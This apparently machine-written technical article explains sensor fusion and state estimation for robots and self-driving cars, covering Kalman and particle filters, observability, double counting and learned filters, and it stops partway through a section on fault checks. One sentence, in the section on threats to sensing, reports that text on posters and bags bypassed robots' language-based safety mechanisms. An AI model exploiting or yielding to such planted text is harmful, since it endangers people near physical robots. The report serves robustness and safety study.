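# Sensor fusion and state estimation as a robustness layer for embodied AI agents

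## Sensors, state estimates and policies

An embodied AI agent is an AI system that controls a body in the physical world, such as a delivery robot, a drone or a self-driving car. All the information it has for choosing its next move comes from sensors, which are imperfect. State estimation means using their readings to compute the quantities the agent needs to act, such as its position and speed. Sensor fusion is the part of state estimation that combines readings from several sensors, or from several moments, into one estimate.

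Designers can give an agent's decision-making part only an explicit state estimate, or they can train a single network to map raw sensor data to actions. The first approach has a reputation for robustness, meaning that the agent keeps behaving acceptably when its sensor data are noisy, faulty or manipulated. It also discards information, and engineers disagree about which effect matters more.

### From sensors to motors

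When a delivery robot rolls down a corridor towards a doorway, its next move depends on its own position, heading and speed, where the door frame is, how far the door is open, and whether anybody is coming through. Together these quantities make up the state, which must be complete enough that nothing else about the past affects what can happen next. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a vehicle near an obstacle. A vehicle moving towards the obstacle has a very different future from one at the same position moving away from it, so the state must include velocity as well as position.

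Each sensor on the robot produces measurements, which are related to the state but noisy and incomplete. The wheel encoders count rotations, which gives the distance travelled as long as the tyres grip. The inertial sensor measures acceleration and rate of turn. The camera produces a grid of pixel values in which the door frame appears as a pair of edges.

Engineers combine these sensors because they fail in different ways. Wheel encoders are reliable over short distances but drift when a wheel slips, as *Minimalist Visual Inertial Odometry* (2026) explains. Inertial sensors drift because calculating position from them means integrating a noisy acceleration twice. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² puts the position off by half a metre after ten seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. Camera images can correct both kinds of drift because landmarks such as a door frame stay in place. *Mobile Robot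 Localization via Indoor Positioning System and Odometry Fusion* (2025) shows the same effect with wheel odometry and an indoor positioning system. Odometry alone had drifted well away from the true path by the end of the run, while the positioning system gave fixes that jumped about but did not drift. Fusing the two with a version of the Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for combining such measurements, reduced both errors.

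The output is a state estimate, the computed best guess of the state: the door frame is 2.9 metres ahead and a little to the left, the door is about 70 degrees open, and the agent is moving at 0.8 metres per second. Ideally the estimate includes its uncertainty, say ten centimetres either way on the distance. The policy, which is the rule or trained network that chooses actions, turns this into a forward speed and a turning rate, and a motor controller converts those into currents. Then the sensors deliver new readings and the cycle repeats, many times a second.

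### Choosing actions without knowing the state

The usual mathematical description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and "partially observable" means that the agent gets measurements in place of the state itself. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, build it from nine ingredients:

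- $S$, $A$ and $\Omega$ are the sets of possible states, actions and observations ("observation" being this literature's word for a measurement).
- $T$ gives $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For the robot this covers how it rolls, slips and turns.
- $O$ gives $P(o' \mid s', a)$, the probability of measurement $o'$ if the new state is $s'$. This is the model of the sensors.
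- $R(s,a)$ is the reward for an action in a state, $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) sets how much later rewards count, and $h$ is the number of steps in the task.
- $b_0$ is the probability distribution over states at the start.

The belief $b$ is the full probability distribution over states, given all measurements and actions so far. After action $a$ and measurement $o'$, Bayes' rule updates it:

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o' \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\eta}$$

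The sum applies the motion model to the old belief to predict the new state. The factor in front raises the probability of states that would explain the new measurement and lowers the rest, and $\eta$ rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A policy in a POMDP maps beliefs to actions. The belief is a sufficient statistic of the history, which means that it can replace the whole record of past measurements and actions for choosing the next action.

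A toy problem that Lauri and colleagues use shows why the uncertainty matters as well as the best guess. An agent faces two doors, with a treasure behind one (reward 10) and a tiger behind the other (reward −100). Listening has a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. If the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left, its belief that the tiger is there rises from 0.5 to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door would still be a mistake, because the expected reward is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second sound also comes from the left, the belief rises to about 0.97 and the expected reward of opening becomes roughly +6.7. A policy that treated the best guess as the truth, a shortcut known as certainty equivalence, would open the door after the first sound, one step too early. The delivery robot can similarly reduce its uncertainty by slowing down before the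 doorway to collect a few more camera frames.

Planning over full beliefs is computationally intractable in the worst case, so practical systems approximate, and many pass the policy only a best guess with some margin of error. The separation principle guarantees that the estimator and the controller can be designed independently without losing performance if the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic, but robots in corridors don't meet these conditions.

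### Three designs

In a modular system, perception and estimation produce an explicit state estimate, and the policy receives only that estimate. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026), a review of self-driving designs, divides the chain into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Any of these stages can involve learning. *VIGOR-MPC* (Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes modular pipelines that end in a classical controller from ones that end in a learned controller. A network that learned to steer the delivery robot from door position and speed alone would be a learned controller of this kind.

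An end-to-end policy is a single trained system that maps sensor data to actions without needing an explicit state estimate. Kapse traces the idea back to ALVINN, a road-following network from 1989. ALVINN took in a 30-by-32 camera image and an 8-by-32 grid of laser ranges, passed them through 29 hidden units and output how sharply to turn.

Hybrid designs train the whole chain end to end but also output a readable state. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one that runs in its driverless taxis. The components exchange learned embeddings, lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training, and training signals flow back through the entire network. The system also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, which Waymo uses for safety checks while driving. A smaller example is SkyDreamer, an end-to-end policy for racing drones that also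 outputs an estimate of the drone's state.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large models that map camera images and a language instruction to robot actions, and most are end-to-end policies. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, gives the usual form as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$ with $o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$. The policy takes the camera images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$ and the robot's joint readings $q_t$, and outputs a chunk $A_t$ of the next several actions. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) notes that the robot's competence is then stored in frozen weights rather than in a program that somebody could inspect.

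Most VLAs also use only the current time step. Kadam and Parsa say this is because long histories take a lot of computation, and because a policy that learns from them may come to rely on signals that merely accompany the right action. Ignoring history can make a policy less robust, since a single image does not show how fast a door is swinging, and a policy without memory cannot average out noise over several frames.

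Some VLAs do produce readable intermediate outputs. MolmoAct outputs depth information and an editable trajectory before its actions. Embodied chain-of-thought trains a model to write out plans, bounding boxes and gripper positions before acting, and it raised the success rate of the open model OpenVLA by 28 percentage points without extra robot data. These methods are steps towards the hybrid, but they still differ from the modular design. Even in hierarchical VLAs, where one model passes an explicit subtask or path to another, the low-level policy still receives the camera images in Kadam and Parsa's formulation.

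Self-driving cars have developed differently. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) found that modular systems were still dominant on the road, and that a range of intermediate designs was emerging in research and at companies such as Tesla and Wayve.

The terminology causes some confusion. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy, and that engineers can also train a network with distinct modules this way. Using several sensors, including an explicit estimator and withholding raw data from the policy are also separate choices, and systems combine them differently.

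| System | Several kinds of sensor | Explicit state estimate | Policy receives only the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular delivery robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ALVINN | Yes (camera, laser) | No | No |
| Typical VLA for manipulation | Yes (cameras, joint sensors) | No | No |
| Waymo's hybrid | Yes (camera, lidar, radar) | Yes | No, learned embeddings too |

### Four threats to sensing

Random noise is the mildest threat. Successive readings of the distance to the door frame scatter around the true value. If their errors are independent, the average of $n$ readings has a typical error $\sqrt{n}$ times smaller than that of a single reading.

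Averaging does not correct a sensor fault. A camera knocked two degrees out of line, or an encoder stuck at zero, is wrong in the same way every time. In practice, the boundary between faults and noise is blurry. Trisovic and colleagues describe perception errors in camera-based racing as small noise mixed with occasional large outliers. The mixture varies with viewing angle, lighting and scene content, and is hard to model or bound reliably. A slipping wheel is also hard to classify, because the encoder counts rotations correctly but the assumed relationship between rotation and distance no longer holds.

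A system can fail even when all its sensors work, if conditions differ from its training data. A camera may record a glass door accurately, but a detector trained on wooden doors may misread the image. Ullrich and colleagues describe real traffic as an open-ended long tail of rare and novel situations, and mention automated cars that got stuck in fresh concrete or failed to clear the way for emergency vehicles.

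In a deliberate attack, a person chooses the error and can pick one that looks plausible, whereas a broken encoder produces a plausible error only by accident. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research lab for the safety of physical AI, point to real-world robot trials in which text on posters and bags bypassed language-based safety mechanisms. The attacks worked across lighting conditions, distances and viewing angles. Because these threats differ, a defence against one may be useless against another. For example, an estimator that removes noise well may do nothing about the glass door.

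Writers on the safety of physical AI care about robustness because a robot's mistakes are often impossible to undo. Alt and colleagues add that a failure in one layer of a robot's software can cause unintended behaviour in every layer downstream. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* lists accidental harm from a lack of robustness in unusual situations alongside misuse and misalignment, and calls physical AI a blind spot of AI safety research. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, count physical harm among the risks that need policymakers' attention now.

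### The case for and against an explicit estimate

Advocates of an explicit state estimate usually start with redundancy. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies precise geometry, cameras read signs and traffic-light colours, and radar tracks velocity through rain, fog and dust. An estimator can compare such sources and keep working when one fails. But this is an argument for more sensors rather than for an explicit estimate, because an end-to-end network can take in the same readings. Whether the network learns to cross-check them is an empirical question.

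Using physics and history is more specific to estimators. A delivery robot cannot jump two metres sideways between camera frames, so an estimator with a motion model can discount any measurement that implies it did. A policy with memory might learn to do the same. Lee grants that such policies implicitly perform some state estimation, if the history contains informative measurements and training teaches the policy to use them.

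Engineers can log, bound and check an interface made up of a dozen numbers with physical units, which they cannot do with a million pixels. Fixed interfaces also let them test each module alone. Understanding AI explains that engineers who know which objects are in a scene can check whether the fusion module found them. According to Ullrich and colleagues, a team can also update one module without securing the whole system again, as long as every module meets its specification. They warn that this stops working well once modules depend on each other in both directions. Alt and colleagues also point out that verifying that the physical world is in a safe state requires perception, so the check can inherit the error it is supposed to catch.

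Waymo, the strongest advocate of checking, equips its cars with a separate validation layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. Its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in criticizing its competitors, but Ullrich and colleagues, who have no robotaxi business, agree that end-to-end driving systems are harder to interpret and verify, and that the early ones were more sensitive to shifts away from their training data.

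The main objection is lost information. Kapse notes that an object detector typically passes on a box and a class label but drops the context of the scene. Ullrich and colleagues compare two roads with similar free space ahead of the car. One is a highway with a jam in the right-hand lane, and the other runs past a school where a bus is waiting and children may step out between parked cars. A policy that received only the free space would have no basis for driving differently on the two roads. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, whose system does output explicit objects, told Understanding AI that driving involves "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer".

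A related complaint is that designers must decide in advance which variables make up the state and how the sensors err. A filter designed on the assumption that tyres grip will give wrong estimates with high confidence on a wet floor. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the company gave up its explicit, modular approach because "codifying human values was really difficult", even though that approach was much easier to debug. Waymo complains of "brittle human priors" and of collections of small specialised modules that nobody can maintain at scale.

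Errors in perception carry through to planning and action. In Kapse's example, a perception module misclassifies a traffic light, and the planner then computes a path that can end in a collision. Lee calls accurate estimation from partial observations, such as images with occlusions, notoriously difficult. A policy that receives only the estimate has no other source to fall back on. If the estimator puts the door frame 20 centimetres too far to the left, the delivery robot will steer into the wall even if its policy works correctly. The severity of such errors depends a good deal on whether the estimate comes with a usable margin of error, because the policy can then at least slow down and wait for more camera frames before it commits.

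## How a filter fuses measurements into one estimate

A filter keeps a running estimate of the state and revises it whenever a measurement arrives. The same calculation produces the estimate's margin of error, which helps a policy only if it is roughly right.

### Prediction and correction

The Bayes filter is the general form that practical filters approximate. It repeats the POMDP's belief update in two steps. Prediction applies the motion model to the old belief, and correction reweights the result by how likely the new measurement is in each state.

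The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) follows a robot through one cycle of prediction and correction. The robot is 2 metres along a hallway and receives a command to advance half a metre. The predicted belief is centred on 2.5 metres, and it is wider than before because slight wheel slip gives the true displacement a standard deviation of 10 cm. A range sensor then measures 2.4 metres to the next door. If the map shows a door about that far ahead of the predicted position, the correction narrows the belief around 2.5 metres. In a hallway with many identical doors, several positions fit the reading equally well, so the belief keeps several peaks until later measurements eliminate the wrong ones.

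Exact calculation is rarely feasible. For a modest building, a grid of one-metre squares and one-degree headings has hundreds of thousands of cells, and each additional state variable multiplies that number. Practical filters therefore differ mainly in how they store the belief more compactly.

### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter stores the belief as a Gaussian, or bell curve, which takes only a mean $\mu_t$ and a covariance $\Sigma_t$. This is exact if the initial belief is Gaussian and both models are linear with independent Gaussian noise:

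$$x_t = A_t x_{t-1} + B_t u_t + \epsilon_t, \qquad z_t = C_t x_t + \delta_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $u_t$ the command sent to the motors and $z_t$ the measurement. The matrix $A_t$ describes how the state evolves without commands, $B_t$ gives the effect of the command, and $C_t$ relates the state to what the sensor measures. The process noise $\epsilon_t$ has covariance $Q_t$, which measures how far off the motion model tends to be in one step. The measurement noise $\delta_t$ has covariance $R_t$.

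Prediction moves the mean and widens the covariance. Bars mark predicted values, and $\top$ denotes the transpose of a matrix:

$$\bar\mu_t = A_t\mu_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad \bar\Sigma_t = A_t\Sigma_{t-1}A_t^\top + Q_t$$

Correction starts from the innovation $\tilde z_t$, the difference between the measurement and its predicted value. $S_t$ is the covariance that the innovation should have, and $K_t$ is the Kalman gain:

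$$\tilde z_t = z_t - C_t\bar\mu_t, \qquad S_t = C_t\bar\Sigma_t C_t^\top + R_t, \qquad K_t = \bar\Sigma_t C_t^\top S_t^{-1}$$

The gain sets how much of the innovation the filter adds to the predicted mean:

$$\mu_t = \bar\mu_t + K_t\tilde z_t$$

The new covariance $\Sigma_t$ is the predicted covariance $\bar\Sigma_t$ minus $K_tC_t\bar\Sigma_t$. When the state is a single number that the sensor measures directly, the gain is the predicted variance divided by the sum of the predicted and measurement variances. The gain approaches 1 when the sensor is much more precise than the prediction and 0 when it is much less precise.

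Under these assumptions, no other estimator has a smaller mean squared error. The measurement $z_t$ affects only the mean. The covariance depends on $A$, $C$, $Q$ and $R$ alone, so it shrinks by the same amount whether or not the measurements agree with the predictions. The margin of error that reaches the policy is therefore only as accurate as the designer's models. Disagreement does appear in the innovation, so gating discards measurements whose innovations are implausibly large.

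### Two sensors and a prediction

Suppose an ultrasonic sensor on the delivery robot puts a wall 10 metres away with variance 4 m², and a laser puts it 12 metres away with variance 1 m². If their errors are independent, the best combination weights each reading by its inverse variance:

$$\hat x = \frac{10/4 + 12/1}{1/4 + 1/1} = 11.6 \text{ m}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{1/4 + 1/1} = 0.8 \text{ m}^2$$

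The laser gets 80% of the weight, but the ultrasonic sensor still helps because the fused estimate has a variance of 0.8, lower than the laser's variance of 1. A plain average would give 11 metres with a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the laser alone.

The Kalman filter reaches the same answer by adding one source at a time. It starts from an estimate of 10 metres with variance 4. The laser reads 12 metres with variance 1, so the gain is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The correction moves the estimate by 0.8 × 2 metres to 11.6 metres, and the variance falls to (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8.

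The filter treats the prediction from the last time step as one more source. If the prediction puts the wall at 11 metres with variance 2, the inverse variances add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.75. The fused estimate is 11.4 metres with variance 0.57.

When a sensor sends no reading, the filter skips that sensor's correction and the process noise accumulates. If the motion model adds 0.3 m² of variance per step and both sensors drop out when the variance is 0.8 m², the variance grows to 1.1, then 1.4, and reaches 3.8 after ten steps. A laser reading that arrives then has a gain of 0.79, compared with 0.52 after a single step, so the estimate moves further towards the new reading.

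If only the laser fails, the estimate degrades less. In this example, its variance settles at about 0.36 m² with both sensors working and about 0.96 m² with the ultrasonic sensor alone. The latter is still far below the ultrasonic sensor's own variance of 4 m², because the prediction carries forward information from many earlier readings. This robustness comes from the filter's memory and motion model as much as from the second sensor, but it depends on the filter receiving no data from the failed laser. If the laser keeps sending wrong readings, the filter gives them full weight unless something detects the fault.

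Each row of $C_t$ relates one measurement to the state, which lets the filter combine sensors that measure different quantities. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a car's state is its position, speed and acceleration. Lidar and satellite positioning both measure the position, while an inertial sensor measures the acceleration. The designer can also add a sensor's constant error to the state, and the filter then estimates it along with the other variables.

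Azhari, Han and colleagues (2026) describe ADR-VINS, a filter for racing drones, in *Robust Tightly-Coupled Filter-Based Monocular Visual-Inertial State Estimation and Graph-Based Evaluation*. The filter tracks 15 numbers, which cover the errors in position, velocity and orientation and the biases of the accelerometer and gyroscope. Many earlier racing systems first computed a complete camera pose from the corners of a gate, which takes at least four visible corners. ADR-VINS uses the pixel position of each corner directly in its correction step and can work with as few as two. An explicit estimator apparently loses less information if its inputs stay close to the raw data.

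Fusion also requires all measurements to share a coordinate frame and a clock. Gammelli and colleagues describe a radar packet that arrives 30 milliseconds after the measurement was taken. If the object is approaching at 30 metres per second, treating the packet as current puts the object 0.9 metres too far away. They solve this by storing the last second or so of estimates, inserting the late measurement at its true time and recomputing every later estimate.

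### Curved models, several hypotheses and whole trajectories

Few sensors produce measurements that are linear in the state. For example, the distance from a robot at $(p_x, p_y)$ to a landmark at $(\ell_x, \ell_y)$ is $\sqrt{(\ell_x-p_x)^2+(\ell_y-p_y)^2}$, which no matrix $C_t$ can express. The extended Kalman filter approximates such a function by its tangent at the current estimate. It still predicts the state and the measurement with the full nonlinear models, but uses their Jacobians (matrices of derivatives) in place of $A_t$ and $C_t$ in the covariance and gain equations.

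Approximating the models by their tangents works well when the models curve only mildly across the range of plausible states. If the robot is close to a landmark and unsure of its heading, the tangent is a poor approximation, and the filter can become overconfident or lose track of the true state. The unscented Kalman filter handles stronger curvature. It passes $2n+1$ chosen points, for $n$ state variables, through the original functions and computes a new mean and covariance from the results. It needs no derivatives but evaluates the models more often.

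Both versions still assume a single peak. A robot that has just started up in a building with two identical corridors has two good hypotheses, and a Gaussian fitted to both has its mean somewhere between them, possibly inside a wall. A particle filter represents the belief as a set of sample states, often around a thousand. Each cycle has three steps:

1. Move every particle according to the motion model, with random noise.
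2. Weight each particle by how probable the new measurement would be if that particle were the true state.
3. Draw a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so that good hypotheses multiply and poor ones die out.

The drawback is that computation rises steeply with the number of state variables. Gammelli and colleagues note that many systems use such a method to locate the robot roughly and then switch to a Kalman filter for fast tracking.

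A filter summarises the past in its current belief and cannot go back to revise an old position. A factor graph keeps past positions as unknowns and solves for all of them together:

$$Y^\star = \arg\min_Y \sum_k r_k(Y_k)^\top\, \Omega_k\, r_k(Y_k)$$

Here $Y$ contains every unknown, such as past poses, landmark positions and sensor biases. The residual $r_k$ is the gap between the measured and expected values of measurement $k$, and $\Omega_k$ is the inverse of that measurement's covariance, so precise measurements count for more. Each residual depends on only a few unknowns $Y_k$, so most entries in the resulting equations are zero and a computer can solve very large problems.

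Mapping is the classic use. When a robot returns to a place it visited ten minutes earlier, the new measurement links two points far apart along its path, and the optimisation spreads the accumulated drift over the whole loop. Designers can also replace the squared residual with a function that grows more slowly, so that one false match does not distort the entire map.

On a public drone-racing dataset, Azhari and colleagues measured an average position error of 14.3 cm for their online filter and 6.0 cm for an offline factor graph. Some of that difference arises because the offline method also used measurements from later in the flight. Incremental factor graphs can run in real time, but like the filter, they cannot use later measurements.

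### Observability

All of these methods assume that the sensors provide enough information. A state is observable if the measurements over time and the known commands determine it uniquely. For a linear model with constant $A$ and $C$ and $n$ state variables, the standard test is whether stacking the matrices $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ gives a matrix of rank $n$.

Suppose a robot's state is its position and speed, with time step $\Delta t$. A sensor that measures position has $C = [1\;\;0]$ and $CA = [1\;\;\Delta t]$. These rows are independent, so both variables are observable, and the filter can infer speed from successive positions. A wheel encoder that measures only speed has $C = CA = [0\;\;1]$. These rows have rank 1, and speed readings alone cannot determine where the robot started. The position variance in a correctly designed filter then grows without limit.

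Sensors can also leave less obvious gaps in the estimate. A single camera cannot determine absolute size, because a small room close by and a large room further away produce the same images. The filter needs an inertial sensor or an object of known size to determine the scale. Satellite positioning does not give a stationary robot its heading. A map built only from relative measurements can shift or rotate as a whole without contradicting any of them, so the designer has to fix one pose by assumption.

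Several sensors together can still leave part of the state unmeasured. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, analyses two sensors with measurement matrices $H_1$ and $H_2$, each scaled by its sensor's noise. The matrix $J = H_1^\top H_1 + H_2^\top H_2$ shows how strongly the pair constrains each direction of the state. If $Jx = 0$ for some direction $x$, neither sensor responds to a change in that direction. Graf warns against judging how well a direction is constrained from the sensors' relative contributions, since two sensors can contribute equally to a direction that both barely measure. The analysis also shows which sensors are single points of failure. If only one sensor responds to a direction, losing it makes that part of the state unobservable.

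### Double counting

Inverse-variance weighting assumes independent errors. Suppose the delivery robot receives an estimate with variance 1 from a second robot, then receives the same estimate again through a third. The formula gives a variance of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, but the repeated estimate adds no information, so the true variance is still 1. After ten copies, the formula would give 0.1. More generally, the average of two estimates with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$ has variance $(1+\rho)/2$, which is 0.5 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones.

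Exact copies of data are easy to remove, but partial overlap is hard to trace. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists four sources of overlap among cooperating drones: shared starting assumptions, overlapping observations, common motion models and relayed messages. A single robot has the same problem if two of its detectors use the same camera. The resulting overconfidence has a lasting effect because it lowers the filter's gain for later measurements, including good ones that would have corrected the estimate.

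The standard remedy for unknown correlation is covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997. It fuses two estimates $(\mu_1, \Sigma_1)$ and $(\mu_2, \Sigma_2)$ as follows:

$$\Sigma_{CI}^{-1} = \omega\,\Sigma_1^{-1} + (1-\omega)\,\Sigma_2^{-1}$$

$$\mu_{CI} = \Sigma_{CI}\left(\omega\,\Sigma_1^{-1}\mu_1 + (1-\omega)\,\Sigma_2^{-1}\mu_2\right)$$

The weight $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1, and the designer usually picks the value that makes $\Sigma_{CI}$ smallest. Because the weights add up to one, fusing two copies of an estimate with variance 1 gives variance 1 again. *State Estimation* (2026) notes that the fused estimate is consistent for any choice of $\omega$, meaning that its covariance does not understate the error. This holds for every correlation between the inputs, but only if the input covariances do not understate their errors either.

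The guarantee makes the estimate less precise. In the example with the ultrasonic sensor and the laser, the best choice is to give the laser all the weight, which yields 12 metres with variance 1 instead of 11.6 metres with variance 0.8. For a single quantity, covariance intersection never improves on the better source. It does help when each source is more precise along a different axis. If one estimate has variances 4 and 1 along two axes and the other has 1 and 4, the fused variance is 1.6 on both axes. This is better overall than either input, but twice the variance that fusion would achieve if the errors were known to be independent. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) likewise found the bound very conservative in one of its examples.

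Designers who know something about the overlap can do better. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes methods for completely unknown correlation as mature and partial knowledge as an active research area. Robots can also avoid sending overlapping information. Gammelli and colleagues describe two drones that start from a common estimate and send only the information added by their own new measurements. A ground station can sum these increments and get exactly the result it would have computed from all the raw measurements.

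### Learned filters

A Kalman filter needs a motion model, a sensor model and two noise covariances, and designers often have to guess at least some of these. Learned filters obtain them from data. It matters for robustness how much of the Kalman filter's structure they keep.

Every step of a Kalman filter is differentiable, so a training procedure can pass the error of the final estimate back through the filter to a neural network that processes images. *Geometry of Uncertainty* (Reichlin, Pacciarelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions two examples of such differentiable filters. In 2016, Haarnoja and colleagues used a learned encoder to turn an observation directly into a measurement for the filter. In 2023, Liu and colleagues replaced the Kalman gain with a transformer's attention mechanism, which let the filter handle several kinds of sensor.

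KalmanNet learns only the gain. It predicts the state and the measurement with approximate models, as an extended Kalman filter would, and then applies the correction that *Filtering Jump Markov Systems with Partially Known Dynamics* (2025) writes as

$$\hat x_{t|t} = \hat x_{t|t-1} + K_t^{\theta}\,\Delta y_t$$

where $\hat x_{t|t-1}$ is the prediction, $\Delta y_t$ the innovation and $K_t^\theta$ the output of a recurrent network with weights $\theta$. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) explains that three recurrent units take the place of the process noise, the predicted covariance and the innovation covariance. Training compares the resulting state estimate with the truth and never supervises the gain itself. The designer no longer has to specify $Q$ and $R$, but the original KalmanNet also computes no covariance, so a policy downstream gets a best guess without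 a margin of error.

The loss of structure can also make the estimate itself fragile. In *Unscented KalmanNet*, Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026) simulated a radar tracking a manoeuvring target. One return in ten contained glint, an error of roughly 70 to 160 metres in range and several degrees in bearing, plus random scatter. None of the filters knew when the target would turn. The table gives the root-mean-square position error in metres.

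| Method | Clean returns | Glint returns | All returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar reading used directly | 51.8 | 354.7 | 122.0 |
| Unscented Kalman filter | 89.5 | 114.6 | 92.3 |
| KalmanNet | 52.8 | 355.0 | 122.5 |
| Unscented KalmanNet | 74.2 | 92.9 | 76.2 |

KalmanNet had in effect learned to copy the radar. Its position estimates stayed within about 4.5 metres of the measured range on average, even when that range was badly wrong. So including an explicit estimator did not by itself make the system robust. The ordinary filter limited the errors caused by glint, but on clean returns it was much less accurate than the raw radar, because its model left out the turns and understated the noise.

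Ko and Shafieezadeh's design, Unscented KalmanNet, keeps the unscented filter's full calculation, including its covariance. One network adjusts $Q$ and $R$ within limits, and another adds a bounded correction to the computed gain. Training penalises badly calibrated uncertainty as well as error. In three simulated systems, Unscented KalmanNet reduced the overall error by 26 to 50% compared with the unscented filter. In tests on 11 real drone flights, the average position error fell by 22% and the velocity error by 34%.

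Another successor, *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025), reports accuracy close to that of an optimal Kalman filter even when the measurement noise differed from that in training, but the learned covariances did not always match the actual errors. *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026) learns the motion model as well as the gain, so it keeps only the Kalman filter's alternation of prediction and correction.

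Reichlin and colleagues also keep this alternation but drop the noise model. Their system, METRICMM, maps each sensor's data to a point in a learned space where distance reflects how many actions separate two states. It then weights each sensor by the inverse of its distance from the predicted point. If one sensor's point is 0.1 away from the prediction and another's is 1.0 away, the first gets about ten times the weight. The method needs no noisy training data, and it outperformed other learned representations under seven kinds of corruption absent from its training. But if the prediction is wrong, the sensor closest to it gets the most weight, and the correct sensors get the least.

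### When the model is wrong

A wrong motion model is dangerous in an ordinary Kalman filter too. Suppose the delivery robot measures its position once a second with variance 1 m², and its designer has set the process noise to 0.01 m² because the wheels normally grip well. The gain settles at about 0.095. On a wet floor the wheels now slip by 10 cm every second, always in the same direction. Each correction removes less than a tenth of the accumulated error, which levels off where the corrections balance the slip:

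$$e = \frac{1-K}{K}\,d = \frac{0.905}{0.095} \times 0.1 \approx 0.95 \text{ m}$$

Here $d$ is the slip per step. The filter's standard deviation is only 0.31 metres because the covariance equations don't account for the slip. The estimate is therefore off by three standard deviations, even though the position sensor is working correctly.

Raising the process noise to 0.3 m² cuts the steady error to about 14 cm. But the reported standard deviation doubles to 0.65 m, and on a dry floor the estimate follows the sensor noise more closely. A filter tuned to tolerate a wrong model is therefore less precise in ordinary conditions.

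Ko and Shafieezadeh isolated the same failure in a simulation of the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables. They gave the unscented filter the correct noise covariances and changed only the parameters of the dynamics. They then scored the filter by dividing its squared errors by its stated covariance, which should average 3 for a calibrated filter in this system. The score stayed far above the acceptable range of about 2.6 to 3.4, so the filter was heavily overconfident. In a second test, a hidden spring stiffness jumped by 40 to 70% partway through. The ordinary filter's error rose and stayed high, and even Unscented KalmanNet remained somewhat overconfident.

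One response is to estimate the unknown part of the model along with the state, as filters already do for sensor biases. Banerjee and Goan (2026) argue in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* that this becomes hard when both are uncertain. In their example, a robot with a loose wheel ends up somewhere unexpected. It may have misjudged its position, or its wheel may be faulty. The robot needs to know how far it drifted to infer the fault, but it needs to know how the wheel behaves to calculate the drift. An extended Kalman filter is poorly suited here because it merges the competing explanations into one average.

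A test of this idea used a simulated two-legged walker controlled by a trained policy with memory. In one setting, hiding some of the sensors reduced performance by 19%, and changing the dynamics reduced it by 27%. Doing both reduced it by 77%, well above the 46% sum of the separate losses. But this was one of the severe cases. Across 120 configurations, the combined loss exceeded the sum by more than 5% of baseline performance in only about 13% of them. That share was about 23% when the change in dynamics involved delayed actions and 9% when it did not. The experiment shows that hidden sensors and changed dynamics can compound for a policy with memory, but the walker had no explicit estimator, so the results don't show how much a filter would help.

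Banerjee and Goan propose that when the two uncertainties become entangled, the robot should stop pursuing its goal and make diagnostic movements, such as shifting its weight to find out which wheel is loose. This is sensible in principle, because deliberate movements can distinguish between explanations that passive observation cannot. Their trigger for these movements is less convincing, because the warning signal in the experiment takes the fraction of hidden sensor values and the length of the action delay as known inputs. A robot with an undiagnosed fault would have to estimate those too.

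## Rejecting faulty measurements and noticing degraded sensors

A Kalman filter cannot detect a broken sensor by itself, so practical systems run several checks on sensor data before it reaches the estimate. The early checks are crude but independent of the filter. The later ones use the filter's predictions, which makes them more sensitive, but a wrong estimate can then cause the filter to reject good data or accept bad data.

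### Checks before the filter

Plausibility checks don't need a state estimate. The delivery robot's software can drop a laser reading that is negative, exceeds the sensor's range or arrives too late. It can also flag a sensor that returns exactly the same value many times in a row, since a working sensor nearly always shows some noise. An encoder stuck at zero is harder to catch because a parked robot produces the same reading, so the software has to compare the encoder with the motor commands or the inertial sensor.

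These limits must allow every reading that could occur, so in a 30-metre corridor a reading of 20 metres passes even if the wall is less than 12 metres away.

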